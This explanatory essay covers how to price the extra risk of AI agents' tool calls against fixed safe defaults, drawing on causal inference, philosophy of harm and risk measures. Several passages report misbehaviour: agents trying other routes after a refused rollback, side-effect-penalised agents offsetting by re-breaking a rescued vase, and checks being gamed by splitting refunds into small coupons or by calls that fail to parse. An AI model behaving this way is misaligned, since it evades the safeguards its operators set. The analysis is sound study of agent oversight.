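The expected outcome of giving the rollback command is the average of the outcomes in the states it might produce, weighted by the chance of each state. Suppose a site has a 2% chance of an outage on the old version and a 6% chance on the faulty release. If the command succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, the chance of an outage is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%. But a failed rollback may leave some servers on each version. If every failure does this, and the mixture has a 40% chance of an outage, the overall chance is 0.9 × 2%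 + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. The formula still works as long as the model includes the mixed state.

A single command can also reach the same state in different ways. One rollback tool might restore only the website's code, while another restores a copy of the whole server, erasing every order since the release. Both leave the site running the old version, and a log might list both as "rolled back". Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, study this problem for obesity and cancer. Someone might stay lean by exercising for 45 minutes a day, by exercising for 72 minutes or by changing diet, so no single procedure corresponds to setting a person's weight. They show that the differences between these methods are irrelevant if the methods affect cancer only through obesity. But diet and exercise may also affect cancer directly,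 and then the estimated effect of obesity captures only part of the effect of a diet or exercise programme.

Chen avoids much of this difficulty by treating the tool call itself as the action. Everything that follows from the call then counts towards its loss, including failed attempts, erased orders and notices to customers, so the call can change more than one thing. But the resulting estimate applies only to one tool in one system. Pearl's two-step formula is easier to reuse. If the firm bought a tool that succeeded 99% of the time, it could keep its estimates for each state of the site and replace only the success rates, provided the new tool had no side effects of its own.

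Software that stands between an agent and its tools can carry out the replacement in Pearl's model almost literally, by letting the rollback run or substituting the default, whatever the agent proposed. But the substitution may affect what the agent does next. An agent that chooses to record a proposal has usually finished with the matter, while one that has just had a rollback refused may try another way of restarting the site. In Chen's tests, models differed in how many further actions they proposed after a refusal. Outage rates measured when the agent chose the default itself may therefore underestimate the rates when the software imposes it.

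### From chosen actions to imposed ones

The statistician Philip Dawid has built a theory of causation around the difference between chosen and imposed actions. Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, distinguishes three regimes for a medical treatment. In the first, somebody imposes the treatment; in the second, somebody withholds it; and in the third, the choice depends on an outside source that the investigator does not control. Most available data come from the third regime, but a decision requires predictions for the first two.

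Data from one regime help with another only if something stays the same in both. The simplest assumption is that the outcome depends on the treatment but not on how the patient came to receive it. Dawid warns that this will often be hard to justify, and it is plainly false in the rollback log, because the agent's decision to roll back is a sign that the servers are stressed. The adjusted figures depend on a weaker assumption, that among servers in the same condition, rollbacks lead to outages equally often whether the agent chose them or something else imposed them.

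Dawid's theory also separates the treatment somebody intends from the treatment the patient gets. With agents, this difference is easy to record because the software receives each proposal before it is carried out. The distinction also offers a way to test the weaker assumption. The software could order a rollback in a few randomly chosen cases where the agent proposes the default on a stressed server. If outages followed much more than 10% of these rollbacks, the agent's choices would have depended on something relevant that the label "stressed" does not capture.

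Dawid's approach to decisions requires only a probability distribution, for each available action, over what would follow if the decision-maker took it. The decision-maker then compares the expected losses. Dawid uses no do-operator and makes no claims about what the same patient would have experienced under a different treatment. The toll can be calculated from these distributions alone, so Chen's comparison fits Dawid's theory at least as well as Pearl's.

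Replying to Dawid in *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) accepts that Dawid's variable for the regime can serve the same purpose as the do-operator. Pearl had used a similar variable to introduce the do-operator in 1993, but soon dropped the variable as redundant. His main objection is about where the assumptions come from. If two things vary together in a log, the data alone may fit equally well with either one causing the other, so analysts have to begin with causal knowledge. Pearl thinks that people store this knowledge as a kind of diagram of what responds to what, and that Dawid's lists of statistical independences are much harder to check against it.

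In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2022), a response that shares its main title with his earlier paper, Dawid says that he and Pearl essentially agree on the starting point. Dawid's diagrams contain causal assumptions from the outset, and the extra variable only makes them visible. He then questions whether Pearl's method of replacing an equation with a constant describes well what happens when somebody really intervenes, and he knows of no work that checks this.

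Both methods give 2.8% and 5.6% for the rollback log from the same assumptions, so the choice of notation makes no practical difference here. Dawid's doubt applies to both figures, because an imposed rollback may not behave like the rollbacks in the log.

### What would justify using the log

Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, ask when a decision-maker may treat an available action as an intervention in a model learned from data. They imagine an author who finds that romance novels sell better than science fiction, even after allowing for each writer's earlier sales. In the data, "romance" is a label the bookseller gives a finished book. The author can only decide to write a romance, and the result may be poor if all their experience is in science fiction.

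One possible justification is that the same inputs always lead to the same distribution of outcomes, whoever or whatever produced those inputs. Johnston and colleagues call this conditionally independent and identical responses. They prove that, under this assumption, if the author had enough data on other writers' books, the sales of 1,000 of the author's own books would add nothing to the forecast. Few people would accept that conclusion. The assumption is more plausible for systems that people have engineered to be regular, such as a light switch or a function in a computer program.

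An agent's tool call is only partly engineered to have regular effects. The code that puts the old version back on the servers should do the same thing whoever calls it. But whether an outage follows also depends on how many customers are visiting the site and how quickly an engineer notices a problem, which nobody has engineered to be regular.

Johnston and colleagues therefore propose a weaker assumption, which they call precedent. Under this assumption, everything the decision-maker can do, in any circumstances they may face, has happened before, and the data include the results. The decision-maker need not know which past cases match their own. In one example, people tried to control their weight with help from dieticians, sports coaches, general practitioners or surgeons. If people with the same final weight had the same death rate whichever help they used, then how they reached that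 weight apparently made no difference to their death rate. Johnston and colleagues prove that such a pattern, together with precedent, can justify treating an action as an intervention. The proof also requires a technical assumption that rules out exact coincidences, such as surgery being more harmful but surgeons' patients being healthier by exactly enough to hide the harm.

A firm could look for the same pattern in its rollbacks, some of which come from the agent, some from engineers and some from automatic scripts. If all three had the same outage rate on servers in the same condition, it would be more reasonable to expect that rate from a rollback that the software imposed. This would not be proof, because real data can show only that the rates are approximately equal. Past rates could also mislead if a newly installed model used the rollback tool in a way that no earlier agent had, or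 if conditions changed for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a seasonal rise in traffic.

Past rates can also stop applying when the firm acts on them too widely. Johnston and colleagues point out that giving one person $100 makes that person $100 richer, but giving everyone $100 may cause inflation and leave each person less than $100 richer in real terms. The 20% outage rate for defaults on stressed servers comes from 200 cases, in which engineers had few urgent proposals to read. If the firm imposed the default in all 2,000 stressed cases, engineers would receive ten times as many urgent proposals. Each would probably wait longer, and the outage rate could rise well above 20%.

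## What should count as the safe default?

The risk of waiting depends on what the agent does while it waits. A rollback's extra risk relative to the default can rise or fall when the default changes, even if the rollback stays the same. A company therefore needs a rule for choosing defaults. Under Chen's rule, the default is the least externally committing action that still preserves the agent's intent, and it is fixed in advance.

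Fixing the default in advance can make a large difference to the price. Dropping an unused table has an expected loss of $1,000, which is $980 more than recording a proposal. Suppose the operator, the company that runs the agent, could then switch the default to moving the table to an archive that other programs cannot read. If archiving had an expected loss of $900, the extra loss would shrink to $100, although dropping the table would be as dangerous as before.

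It is harder to say what preserves the agent's intent. One of Chen's examples replaces a real trade with a simulated "paper" trade. Unlike a drafted payment, which can still go out once somebody approves it, a paper trade never buys anything. Timing causes a similar difficulty. A recorded proposal to roll back a website describes what the agent wanted to do, but it doesn't roll the website back immediately, as the agent intended.

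### Seven classes of action

Chen's experimental software sorts every action into one of seven classes, each with a fixed default, instead of searching for the least committing alternative each time.

| Class | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Counting the rows in a table | The action itself |
| Adding | Inserting a row, saving a draft | The action itself |
| Modifying, recoverable | Updating a row or an address | Work out the change and record it without applying it |
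| Destroying | Dropping a table | Log the proposed operation |
| Small payment | Issuing a coupon below a set cap | The action itself |
| Large payment | Paying a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
| External commitment | Emailing a customer, filing a report | Refer it to a person and pause the agent |

The software chooses the class from the tool's technical specification, so a tool called "archive" that permanently deletes accounts is classed as destructive. If an action fits several classes, external commitment takes priority, because the company cannot cancel an obligation to somebody else on its own. A bank transfer that also notifies the supplier therefore counts as an external commitment. The contract sets the cap on small payments, and the cap does not rise with the operator's capital reserve. Otherwise an operator with a large reserve could have large refunds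 treated as small ones.

For reading, adding and making small payments, the safe default is the action itself. Extra risk is the difference between the action and its default, so it is zero by definition for these three classes, even when the action does harm. An agent may read confidential records, which is why Chen gives reading a separate budget, although the paper leaves the question of how to value privacy to future work. Adding a row to a list of refunds, for example, can also do damage if another program treats the row as an instruction to pay.

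The exemption for small payments doesn't follow from Chen's general rule either. Drafting a $50 coupon commits the company to less than issuing it, so the rule would make the draft the default. The exemption is better understood as a business decision that such payments are too small to check one by one.

Chen's two May papers also use different defaults for sending an email. The default is to save a draft in the mathematical paper and to refer the matter to a person in the experimental one. A draft may sit unread for a week, whereas a referral immediately takes up someone's time. The same email could therefore have a different extra risk in each system.

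The classes also affect the default for the rollback. A rollback overwrites the running version of a website, but engineers can usually reinstall that version, so by Chen's criteria the rollback would probably count as a recoverable modification. The default would then be to work out the change and record it, which does not by itself alert anyone. In a test of Chen's software with live models, refused modifications never reached a person, even in a version that referred refused deletions to one. The earlier estimate of $6,000 for the default assumed that an engineer would see the proposal after 29 minutes. If nobody received an alert, the slow website could keep costing $200 a minute for much longer.

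### When the default does the damage

If the estimates are right, a costly default doesn't have to prevent a useful action. Rolling back loses $5,310 less than the default on average, so its extra expected loss is −$5,310. Chen charges nothing when this figure is negative, so the rollback goes ahead.

But the software adds a safety margin to the estimate to allow for error. If the margin were $6,500, the software would set aside $1,190 for the rollback. If a company had only $1,000 left in its reserve, the software would block the rollback, and the company's expected loss would be $5,310 higher. The wider the margin, the more often this happens, so uncertainty about an action favours the default even when the default is the worse choice.

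The same problem can arise with refunds, where the sums are much smaller. Suppose 97 of every 100 refund requests are legitimate. Paying a fraudulent one costs $200, and making a legitimate customer wait for approval costs $10 on average, because some customers leave. Paying at once has an expected loss of $6 per request, while holding every request for approval has an expected loss of $9.70, even if review is free and catches every fraud. Frauds are easier to see than customers who leave quietly, and a company that counted only wrongful payments would choose the more expensive policy.

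Chen does not claim that charging for risk improves outcomes overall. If an agent has no safer way of doing its task, the charge may just lead to refusal. Chen's mathematical guarantee limits the total extra risk of the actions that the software allows, but not the losses from imposing the default.

A cautious manoeuvre can go badly wrong, as one did after a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side. The car then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after such a collision, and dragged the woman about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the collision for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and published its report in January 2024 with a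 technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. In its recall filing with the US road safety regulator, Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. This event frequency is an estimate of how rarely the manoeuvre would go this badly wrong. It would not have helped the car choose between pulling over and staying where it was, because in this case a person was underneath the car.

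Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay still after this kind of collision. The default would then depend on the circumstances, which is usually an improvement but works only if the software recognises them. A company could do the same with its agents. For example, the default could be to make a proposal when a website is healthy and to roll back immediately when response times pass a set limit. The company could still fix both defaults in advance, as Chen requires, but a faulty monitor might select the wrong one, much as the car's software did.

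### Other baselines

An action can also be compared with baselines other than a cautious alternative. Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems use several, and philosophers have long argued about similar ones in trying to define harm. The choice of baseline greatly affects how we assess the rollback, which has an expected loss of $690.

| Baseline | Loss under the baseline | Extra expected loss from rolling back |
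|---|---|---|
| The agent records a proposal and an engineer responds | $6,000 | −$5,310 |
| The agent does nothing and somebody notices after two hours | $24,000 | −$23,310 |
| The agent does what it would otherwise have done, here a restart of every server | $15,000 | −$14,310 |
| Everything stays as it was just before the action, with no further loss | $0 | $690 |

Only the last baseline makes the rollback look harmful, because it ignores that the website was already losing money and would have continued to do so. Immerman describes a medical version of this mistake in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*. A treatment slows the decline of a patient with a worsening disease. The patient is worse off afterwards than before, but the treatment helped. Immerman concludes that a good baseline should hold external factors constant, which here means including the disease on both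 sides of the comparison.

Philosophers still disagree about this baseline. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a version in which an event harms people if it causes them to be worse off than before. Under this version, the treatment doesn't harm the patient, because the disease causes the decline. Immerman objects that somebody might push a pedestrian out of the way of a car, and the pedestrian might fall and skin a knee. The push causes the pedestrian to be worse off than a moment earlier, yet it may have saved the pedestrian's life. Part of the disagreement is about what harm means. Zhou is defining harm in some respect, and the knee is certainly worse, whereas Immerman means harm overall. A check on an agent's actions needs to measure overall harm, so it has to count the loss that an action prevents.

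Using the previous state as a baseline also creates bad incentives for an AI system trained to avoid side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this in small simulated worlds, where an agent lost points for making parts of the world harder to reach than they were under a baseline. In one world, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a person who was about to eat it. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent had a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because the person would change the world by eating it. An operations agent with the same baseline might undo its colleagues' work to keep the servers as it found them.

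The researchers also tried comparing the world with how it would have turned out if the agent had done nothing from the start. This removed the reason to interfere with the sushi but caused another problem. In a different test environment, a vase was going to fall off the end of a belt and break, and the agent earned a reward for rescuing it. After collecting the reward, the agent could move closer to the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. An agent might similarly restore a website and then bring the fault back, because without the agent the website would have stayed broken.

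The proposed solution is to compare the agent's next action, at each step, with doing nothing at that moment, given everything it has already done. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back on the belt counts as a side effect. This avoided both problems in the simulated worlds. However, it can miss delayed effects unless the agent also predicts how events will unfold after each choice. It can also remove the agent's incentive to repair damage it has already caused. If an agent has paused the nightly backups to free capacity, doing nothing at the next step leaves them paused, so the comparison no longer treats the missing backups as damage to repair.

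Chen's method also sets a new default at each action, but uses a cautious alternative instead of inaction. It counts losses until the end of the period, so the price of pausing the backups should already include the chance that the agent never resumes them. Resuming them later would probably have a negative extra risk, for which the operator pays nothing and receives no credit. The method therefore doesn't reward an agent for cleaning up, but it also doesn't let a repair offset the price of a dangerous action elsewhere.

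According to Immerman, the most popular approach among philosophers of harm is to compare an action with what the agent would otherwise have done. This can make a harmful action count as harmless if the agent would otherwise have done something worse. In a well-known example, a man in a rage chokes somebody, but without his anger management classes he would have dismembered his victim. By this standard, the choking did no harm. Likewise, an agent that would otherwise have erased the whole database could drop one important table and appear to have reduced the company's risk. A default fixed in advance avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what else the agent was inclined to do.

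Immerman also rejects using what the agent ought to have done as the default. In Immerman's example, a parent throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler. The parent did the right thing, so the comparison shows no difference, yet the rock plainly harmed the dog. A similar case for an agent is deleting a customer's records at the customer's legal request, which the company has to do. If the required deletion were its own default, its extra risk would be zero, even though it is irreversible and deleting the wrong customer's records would be harmful.

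Immerman proposes that an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. This gives the expected result for the choking, the dog, the push and the treatment. It also means that neglect is not harm. If you are looking after your niece at the beach and ignore her while she drowns, you have done something terrible, but on this account you have failed to help her. Immerman accepts this, because people can have duties beyond avoiding harm.

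That is a serious limitation for pricing an agent's actions. A company may use an agent because doing nothing is expensive, yet an agent that ignored an outage would always match the baseline. "Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. Immerman notes that even breathing slightly affects other people in the room, and leaves open whether doing nothing means having almost no effect or neither harming nor benefiting anyone. Recording a proposal, by contrast, is a definite act that the company can time and test.

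### Whether a default action can do harm

If the default is the baseline, performing the default can never look harmful, because the difference between an action and itself is zero. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024) raises this objection to a definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, which compares what somebody did with a default action. In the paper's example, a doctor prescribes a standard and very reliable medicine, and the patient has an extremely rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The medicine clearly harmed the patient, but prescribing it was the obvious default, so the comparison shows no harm.

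The Cruise collision has the same structure. If pulling over were the default after a collision, comparing the car's manoeuvre with that default would show no extra loss.

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect. In their account, an event harms somebody if the outcome is worse than that level and the person got it instead of a better one because the event happened instead of some alternative. The patient could expect not to become seriously ill from the medicine. The reaction falls below that level, and the patient would have been better off without the medicine, so by this definition the medicine harmed the patient.

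The default level depends on the circumstances, even when the action and its effect are the same. In one example, a diner leaves no tip. A waiter in the United States can normally expect a tip and is harmed by not receiving one, while a waiter in a European country where tips are unusual has merely failed to gain something.

The list of alternatives matters too. In another example, a driverless car eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer had given the car only one other option, carrying on, which would have injured Bob more severely. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the car harmed Bob, because he could expect not to be injured, but that the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If he is right,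 the car did what Beckers and colleagues call strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have been worse. An agent that can only roll back or record a proposal is in a similar position, since checking the database first might have been better than either.

As a simple default level, a company could set an acceptable loss for each task and count only the loss above it. With a level of $100, the figures for the two earlier tasks are as follows.

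| Task | Expected loss above $100 if the agent acts | Expected loss above $100 under the default |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the table | $998 | $0 |
| Roll back the release | $590 | $5,900 |

The default now has its own score, and the company could tell from the high score for the rollback task that recording a proposal is a poor default there. This calculation is much cruder than the definition by Beckers and colleagues, which also requires causation and determines only whether harm occurred, not how much. They think measuring harm takes more than subtracting one utility from another, particularly when the harm may affect many people.

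Someone also has to choose the default level. Beckers and colleagues criticise Richens and colleagues for not explaining systematically which actions may serve as defaults, but they offer no general method for choosing a default level either. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, because it shows exactly what people disagree about when they disagree about harm. The flexibility is less attractive in an insurance contract, where the operator and the insurer need to agree on the level before a loss occurs.

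The objection does not show that Chen's calculation is wrong, because the toll is a price for extra risk and not a definition of harm. A toll of zero means only that the action is no riskier than its default. The philosopher Alastair Norcross takes a similarly relative view of harm itself, holding that an act can be better or worse than particular alternatives but that no act really harms. Eggleston (2025) argues against this in *Some Acts Really Harm* and defends the standard account. A company can use tolls to choose between two courses of action without taking a side in this debate. But it should not add them up and report the total as the damage its agents have done, because that total leaves out the damage the defaults themselves would cause.

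### What operators gain from a free default

Once defaults affect what an operator pays, the operator has a reason to exploit them. In Chen's tests, the exemption for small payments could be exploited this way. A single $500 refund required 675 units of reserve, so the software blocked it when only 500 units were available. Ten $50 coupons also totaled $500 but required no reserve, because each was below the cap. Chen fixed this by adding up the payments to each customer over a period and checking the total before any went out.

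An agent may produce a tool call that the software cannot read, perhaps because of a missing bracket. The software cannot carry out the call, so nothing is deleted or paid. Treating this as a safe default and charging nothing for it would make an agent that often garbles its calls seem safer and cost less to insure than one that writes them correctly.

Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, works out when this would benefit the operator. Let f be the share of calls that fail, V the value to the operator of a successful call, C the operator's own cost when a call fails, and μ the average toll for a successful call. If failed calls are free, the operator's expected gain per call is

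(1 − f)(V − μ) − fC.

Each successful call brings in V − μ, and each failed one costs C. A higher failure rate therefore benefits the operator exactly when −C is greater than V − μ, or

μ > V + C.

In words, failure pays if the toll it avoids is greater than the value of the lost work plus the cost of the failure.

Chen then inserts figures from earlier experiments. The software set aside an average of about 7,131 units per action, roughly five times the loss from a damaging deletion, because it is designed to estimate high. Chen assumes that a successful call gains the operator 1,350 units (V) and a failed one loses 500 (C). The amount set aside is far more than V + C, which is 1,850, so the operator does better when the model fails. A perfectly reliable model gives the operator −5,781.6 units per call, while a model that always fails gives −500. The same condition held for 45 of the 48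 combinations of V and C that Chen tried.

The model that always fails is Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which produced unreadable calls in all six runs of a pilot. In a larger set of 25 runs, its failure rate was 35.6%, still by far the highest of any model that Chen tested. The published comparison of −500 with −5,781.6 uses the pilot's 100% rate. At 35.6%, the same formula gives about −3,901 units instead of −500. The unreliable model would still be the better choice for the operator, but its advantage would fall from about 5,282 units per call to about 1,880. This assumes that the lower failure rate also applies to actions as expensive as those in the example.

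However, the example is weaker because both options lose money. Failure can lose less than success only if the toll exceeds V + C, so as long as failures cost the operator something, the toll must also exceed the value of a successful call. The operator would do better to stop the agent from attempting such actions at all, but Chen's calculation rules this out by holding the agent's intended actions fixed. The incentive is more realistic for an operator who has to run the agent for other reasons, or who wants a good safety record and benefits when the insurer counts failed calls as accidents avoided.

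One remedy is to send each unreadable call to a person and charge the operator a fee. In Chen's example, a fee of about 5,282 units makes failure as expensive as success, and any higher fee makes it more expensive. The insurer is unlikely to know V and C, but it knows the average toll, and Chen shows that a fee of that amount is always enough if V + C is at least zero. However, honest operators pay the fee too. At 7,131 units per failure, an operator whose agent accidentally garbled one call in a hundred would pay an average of about 71 units per call.

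The experimental software instead lists up to five permitted actions that a garbled call might have meant, and sets aside the largest reserve that any of them would require. If it finds no plausible match, it reports the failure separately rather than counting it as a successful refusal. A garbled call then no longer avoids the reserve for a dangerous action, but a harmless mistake can require a large reserve. A garbled request to count the rows in a table could require as much reserve as dropping the table, if both are among the five closest matches.

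## How is the extra risk of an action calculated?

Once the contract has fixed a default, calculating an action's extra risk takes two forecasts and a subtraction. Chen's formula for the toll is

c(a | h) = ρ(L after do(a), then π) − ρ(L after do(a⁰), then π).

Here, a is the proposed action, a⁰ its default, h the history so far, L the loss and ρ the risk measure. The new element is the continuation policy π, the rule the agent is assumed to follow in its later steps.

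Suppose an agent wants to drop a table that matters less than the one in the earlier example. There is a 2% chance that some program still needs the table, in which case the loss is $10,000. Otherwise there is no loss. The default, recording a proposal, always costs $100. If ρ is the expected loss, the risk is $200 for dropping the table and $100 for the default, so the extra risk is $100.

### If the agent would repair its mistake

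These figures hold only if the table can't be restored. Suppose the agent checks for failing programs the next morning and restores the table from a backup if it finds any. The backup works four times out of five, which reduces the loss to $1,000. Dropping the table would then lead to a loss of $10,000 with probability 0.4% and $1,000 with probability 1.6%. The expected loss falls to $56, which is $44 less than the cost of asking an engineer, so the extra risk of the same command changes from $100 to −$44.

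Chen uses one continuation policy for both forecasts. A policy covers every situation, so the same policy can lead to a repair after the agent drops the table and to no action after the default. If the forecasts used different policies, the result would mix the effect of dropping the table with the effect of having a more careful agent.

The policy also has to describe the agent that will actually run. If the contract assumes a check the next morning but the agent shuts down at midnight, the formula gives −$44 when the true figure is $100. A similar problem arises if the agent tries again after a refusal, because the cost of the default then includes the cost of whatever the next attempt does.

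### Attitude to risk

Expected loss gives a 2% chance of losing $10,000 the same weight as a certain loss of $200. Many companies would rather pay the $200. Chen therefore uses the entropic risk measure as the standard choice:

ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γL)].

The calculation multiplies each possible loss by γ, takes the exponential, averages the results weighted by probability, takes the logarithm and divides by γ. The exponential makes large losses count for much more than small ones. γ sets how much more, and its unit is one over dollars.

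With γ = 0.0005, the $10,000 loss becomes exp(5), or about 148.4, and no loss becomes 1. The average is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 148.4 = 3.95. Its logarithm is 1.373, and dividing that by 0.0005 gives about $2,747. The default's $100 loss is certain, so the calculation leaves it at $100. The extra risk is the difference, about $2,647.

| Risk measure | Dropping the table | Default | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
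| Expected loss | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| Entropic, γ = 0.0001 | $338 | $100 | $238 |
| Entropic, γ = 0.0005 | $2,747 | $100 | $2,647 |
| Entropic, γ = 0.001 | $6,090 | $100 | $5,990 |
| Largest possible loss | $10,000 | $100 | $9,900 |

Every row uses the same causal model, probabilities and losses, so the differences come entirely from attitude to risk. More data about tables would therefore not settle whether $100 or $2,647 is the right price. An insurer could also apply the entropic measure to a catastrophe model's yearly losses, so the measure is not what makes Chen's comparison causal.

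Attitude to risk can change the sign of the extra risk. If the agent would repair four mistakes out of five, the extra risk is −$44 by expected loss but about $840 by the entropic measure with γ = 0.0005. Under the entropic measure, the remaining 0.4% chance of losing $10,000 is enough to make dropping the table look worse than asking.

The entropic measure can also reflect doubt about the probabilities. Acciaio and Penner (2010), in *Dynamic risk measures*, explain that it equals the highest value, over all alternative probabilities, of the expected loss minus a penalty that grows as these move away from the original ones. In the table example, the alternative that gives the highest value raises the chance of damage from 2% to about 75%. The expected loss is then about $7,518, and subtracting a penalty of about $4,771 gives $2,747 again. A company might therefore choose a high γ because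 it dislikes large losses or because it distrusts the 2%.

This caution makes the result very sensitive to rare events. Suppose we add a 1-in-10,000 chance that dropping the table costs $50,000. The expected loss rises by about $5, while the entropic measure rises from $2,747 to about $31,600. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that, for a large class of risk measures, an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough loss can raise the result by any amount. The entropic measure is outside this class, because doubling every loss more than doubles its value, but it behaves the same way. The result can therefore depend mostly on a probability that is very hard to check against data.

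### Prices that reverse overnight

Banks and insurers often use a tail measure, which averages the losses in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 5%. It is easy to explain, but recalculating it as events unfold can lead to contradictory recommendations.

*Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier, 2017) gives a small example that can be applied to an agent with two ways to move a database. There are four equally likely cases, and an overnight test will show whether the true case is among the first two or the last two.

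| Case | Loss with method A | Loss with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

Suppose risk is measured as the average of the worst half of the cases. After the test, two cases remain, so the worst half is the worse of the two. Both methods then score $3,000 if the test points to cases 1 and 2, and $2,000 if it points to cases 3 and 4. They are therefore certain to be equally risky tomorrow, but today the worst half averages $3,000 for method A and $2,500 for method B.

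If we add a $250 fee to method B and make it the default, method A's extra risk is $250 today but will be −$250 tomorrow, whatever the test shows. A check based on this measure would penalize method A today but not tomorrow, even though everyone already knows that the test result cannot matter.

A time-consistent risk measure rules this out. If it is certain to rate one course of action at least as risky as another tomorrow, it must also do so today. The toll may still change when the agent learns something, but not in a direction that was certain beforehand.

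The remedy is to work backwards from the final losses. Chen applies a risk measure over the last step only, then treats the results as losses and applies the measure again over the step before. In the example, method A's risk tomorrow is $3,000 or $2,000, with equal probability. Its risk today is the worst half of those outcomes, which is $3,000. Method B's risk is $3,250 or $2,250 tomorrow, and therefore $3,250 today. The extra risk of method A is −$250 on both days.

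The proof needs little more than a one-step measure that never gives a lower score to higher losses. If method B has a higher score than method A in every situation tomorrow, applying such a measure to tomorrow's scores cannot give method B a lower score today. The same argument applies one step earlier, and so on back to the present. Gérard and colleagues prove that a recursion of this kind is also necessary, meaning that today's ranking is consistent with tomorrow's only if today's score can be calculated from tomorrow's scores.

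Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, note that working backwards gives a result that is harder to interpret and has no simple relation to the original measure. Managers they spoke to worried that it would be too cautious, because it takes the worst of numbers that already describe the worst outcomes. In an example in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), using a recursive tail measure leads to choosing a certain loss of 4 over an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

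For example, suppose an agent loses $5,000 only if something goes wrong at each of three steps, with a one-in-ten chance each time. The chance of the loss is one in a thousand, and the average loss across the worst tenth of all outcomes is $50. A recursive measure that uses the worst tenth of outcomes at each step gives $5,000, because it counts only the cases where every step goes wrong. Iancu and colleagues show that applying the same measure repeatedly can also give a lower figure than applying it once.

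The entropic measure avoids the conflict if γ stays constant. The logarithm at one step cancels the exponential at the next, so working backwards gives the same number as a single calculation. Acciaio and Penner report a proof that only the entropic family is time-consistent among convex measures that depend only on the probabilities of the losses and are affected by every possible loss. (Convex means, roughly, that spreading risk does not increase it.) Expected loss is the limiting case as γ approaches zero. If measures must also double whenever all losses double, Shapiro and Li report that only expected loss and the largest possible loss split exactly into steps. A company that wants a measure between those two therefore has to give up either this doubling property or the match between the recursive figure and the single calculation.

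### What must be fixed first

Chen lists five things that the contract must specify before the toll has a definite value: the default for each action, the continuation policy, the risk measure, the boundary within which to add up actions, and the set of causal models that count as plausible. The definition of loss also includes a final date and a list of costs. Even in the table example, ordinary disagreements about these choices change the result considerably.

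| Assumption | Extra risk by expected loss | Extra risk by entropic measure (γ = 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $100 | $2,647 |
| The default costs $500 | −$300 | $2,247 |
| The agent repairs four mistakes in five | −$44 | $840 |
| The chance of damage is 1% | $0 | $1,712 |
| The period ends before any program needs the table | −$100 | −$100 |

Even after all these choices, Chen does not claim that the toll is the only correct way to divide risk among actions. Two insurers could calculate correctly and still quote different prices for the same deletion.

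If several causal models are plausible, a cautious insurer can calculate the extra risk under each one and charge the highest figure. If the chance of damage is between 1% and 4%, the highest figure under the entropic measure is about $3,762. Chen defines such a premium for giving an agent the power to take irreversible actions. But the proof of time consistency covers only a single model, and taking the worst of several models can bring back the reversal.

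In an example from Iancu and colleagues, a loss of 100 occurs if one of two successive steps goes up and the other goes down. The chance of an upward step is the same both times, 40% under one model and 60% under the other. Today, before the first step, the expected loss is 48 under either model. Tomorrow, whichever way the first step went, one of the models will give a 60% chance that the second goes the other way, so the worst expected loss will be 60. If the default has a certain loss of 50, the premium is zero today and is certain to be 10 tomorrow.

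### One exposure, whole or in parts

An agent may do a job in one action or several, and the company will not want the price to depend on how the agent divides the job. Chen therefore keeps a running total, called the exposure, E, within an underwriting boundary. The contract defines this boundary, such as one company's actions of one type over a rolling period. E might be the total credit, in dollars, that the agent has given to customers.

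The contract assigns a total price Φ(E) to each level of exposure E, and each action costs the amount it adds to that total. Suppose Φ(E) = E²/1000. A first step of 500 raises the total from 0 to 250, so it costs 250. A second step of 500 raises it to 1,000, so it costs 750. Together the two steps cost 1,000, the same as a single step of 1,000. Ten steps of 100 would cost 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 190, which also adds up to 1,000.

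The charges add up to the proper total because each intermediate total is added at the end of one step and subtracted at the start of the next. If the software left out the first step when calculating the charge for the second, it would charge 250 twice, which is only half the proper total. The cancellation doesn't depend on the squared formula, but that formula makes each step's charge larger than the last.

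Chen accepts that the 1,000 could be divided in other ways. One is the Shapley value, which averages what each action would add over every possible order, and would charge 500 for each of the two steps. This seems fairer to whichever action comes second, but software that has to set a price before the first step has no information yet about whether there will be another.

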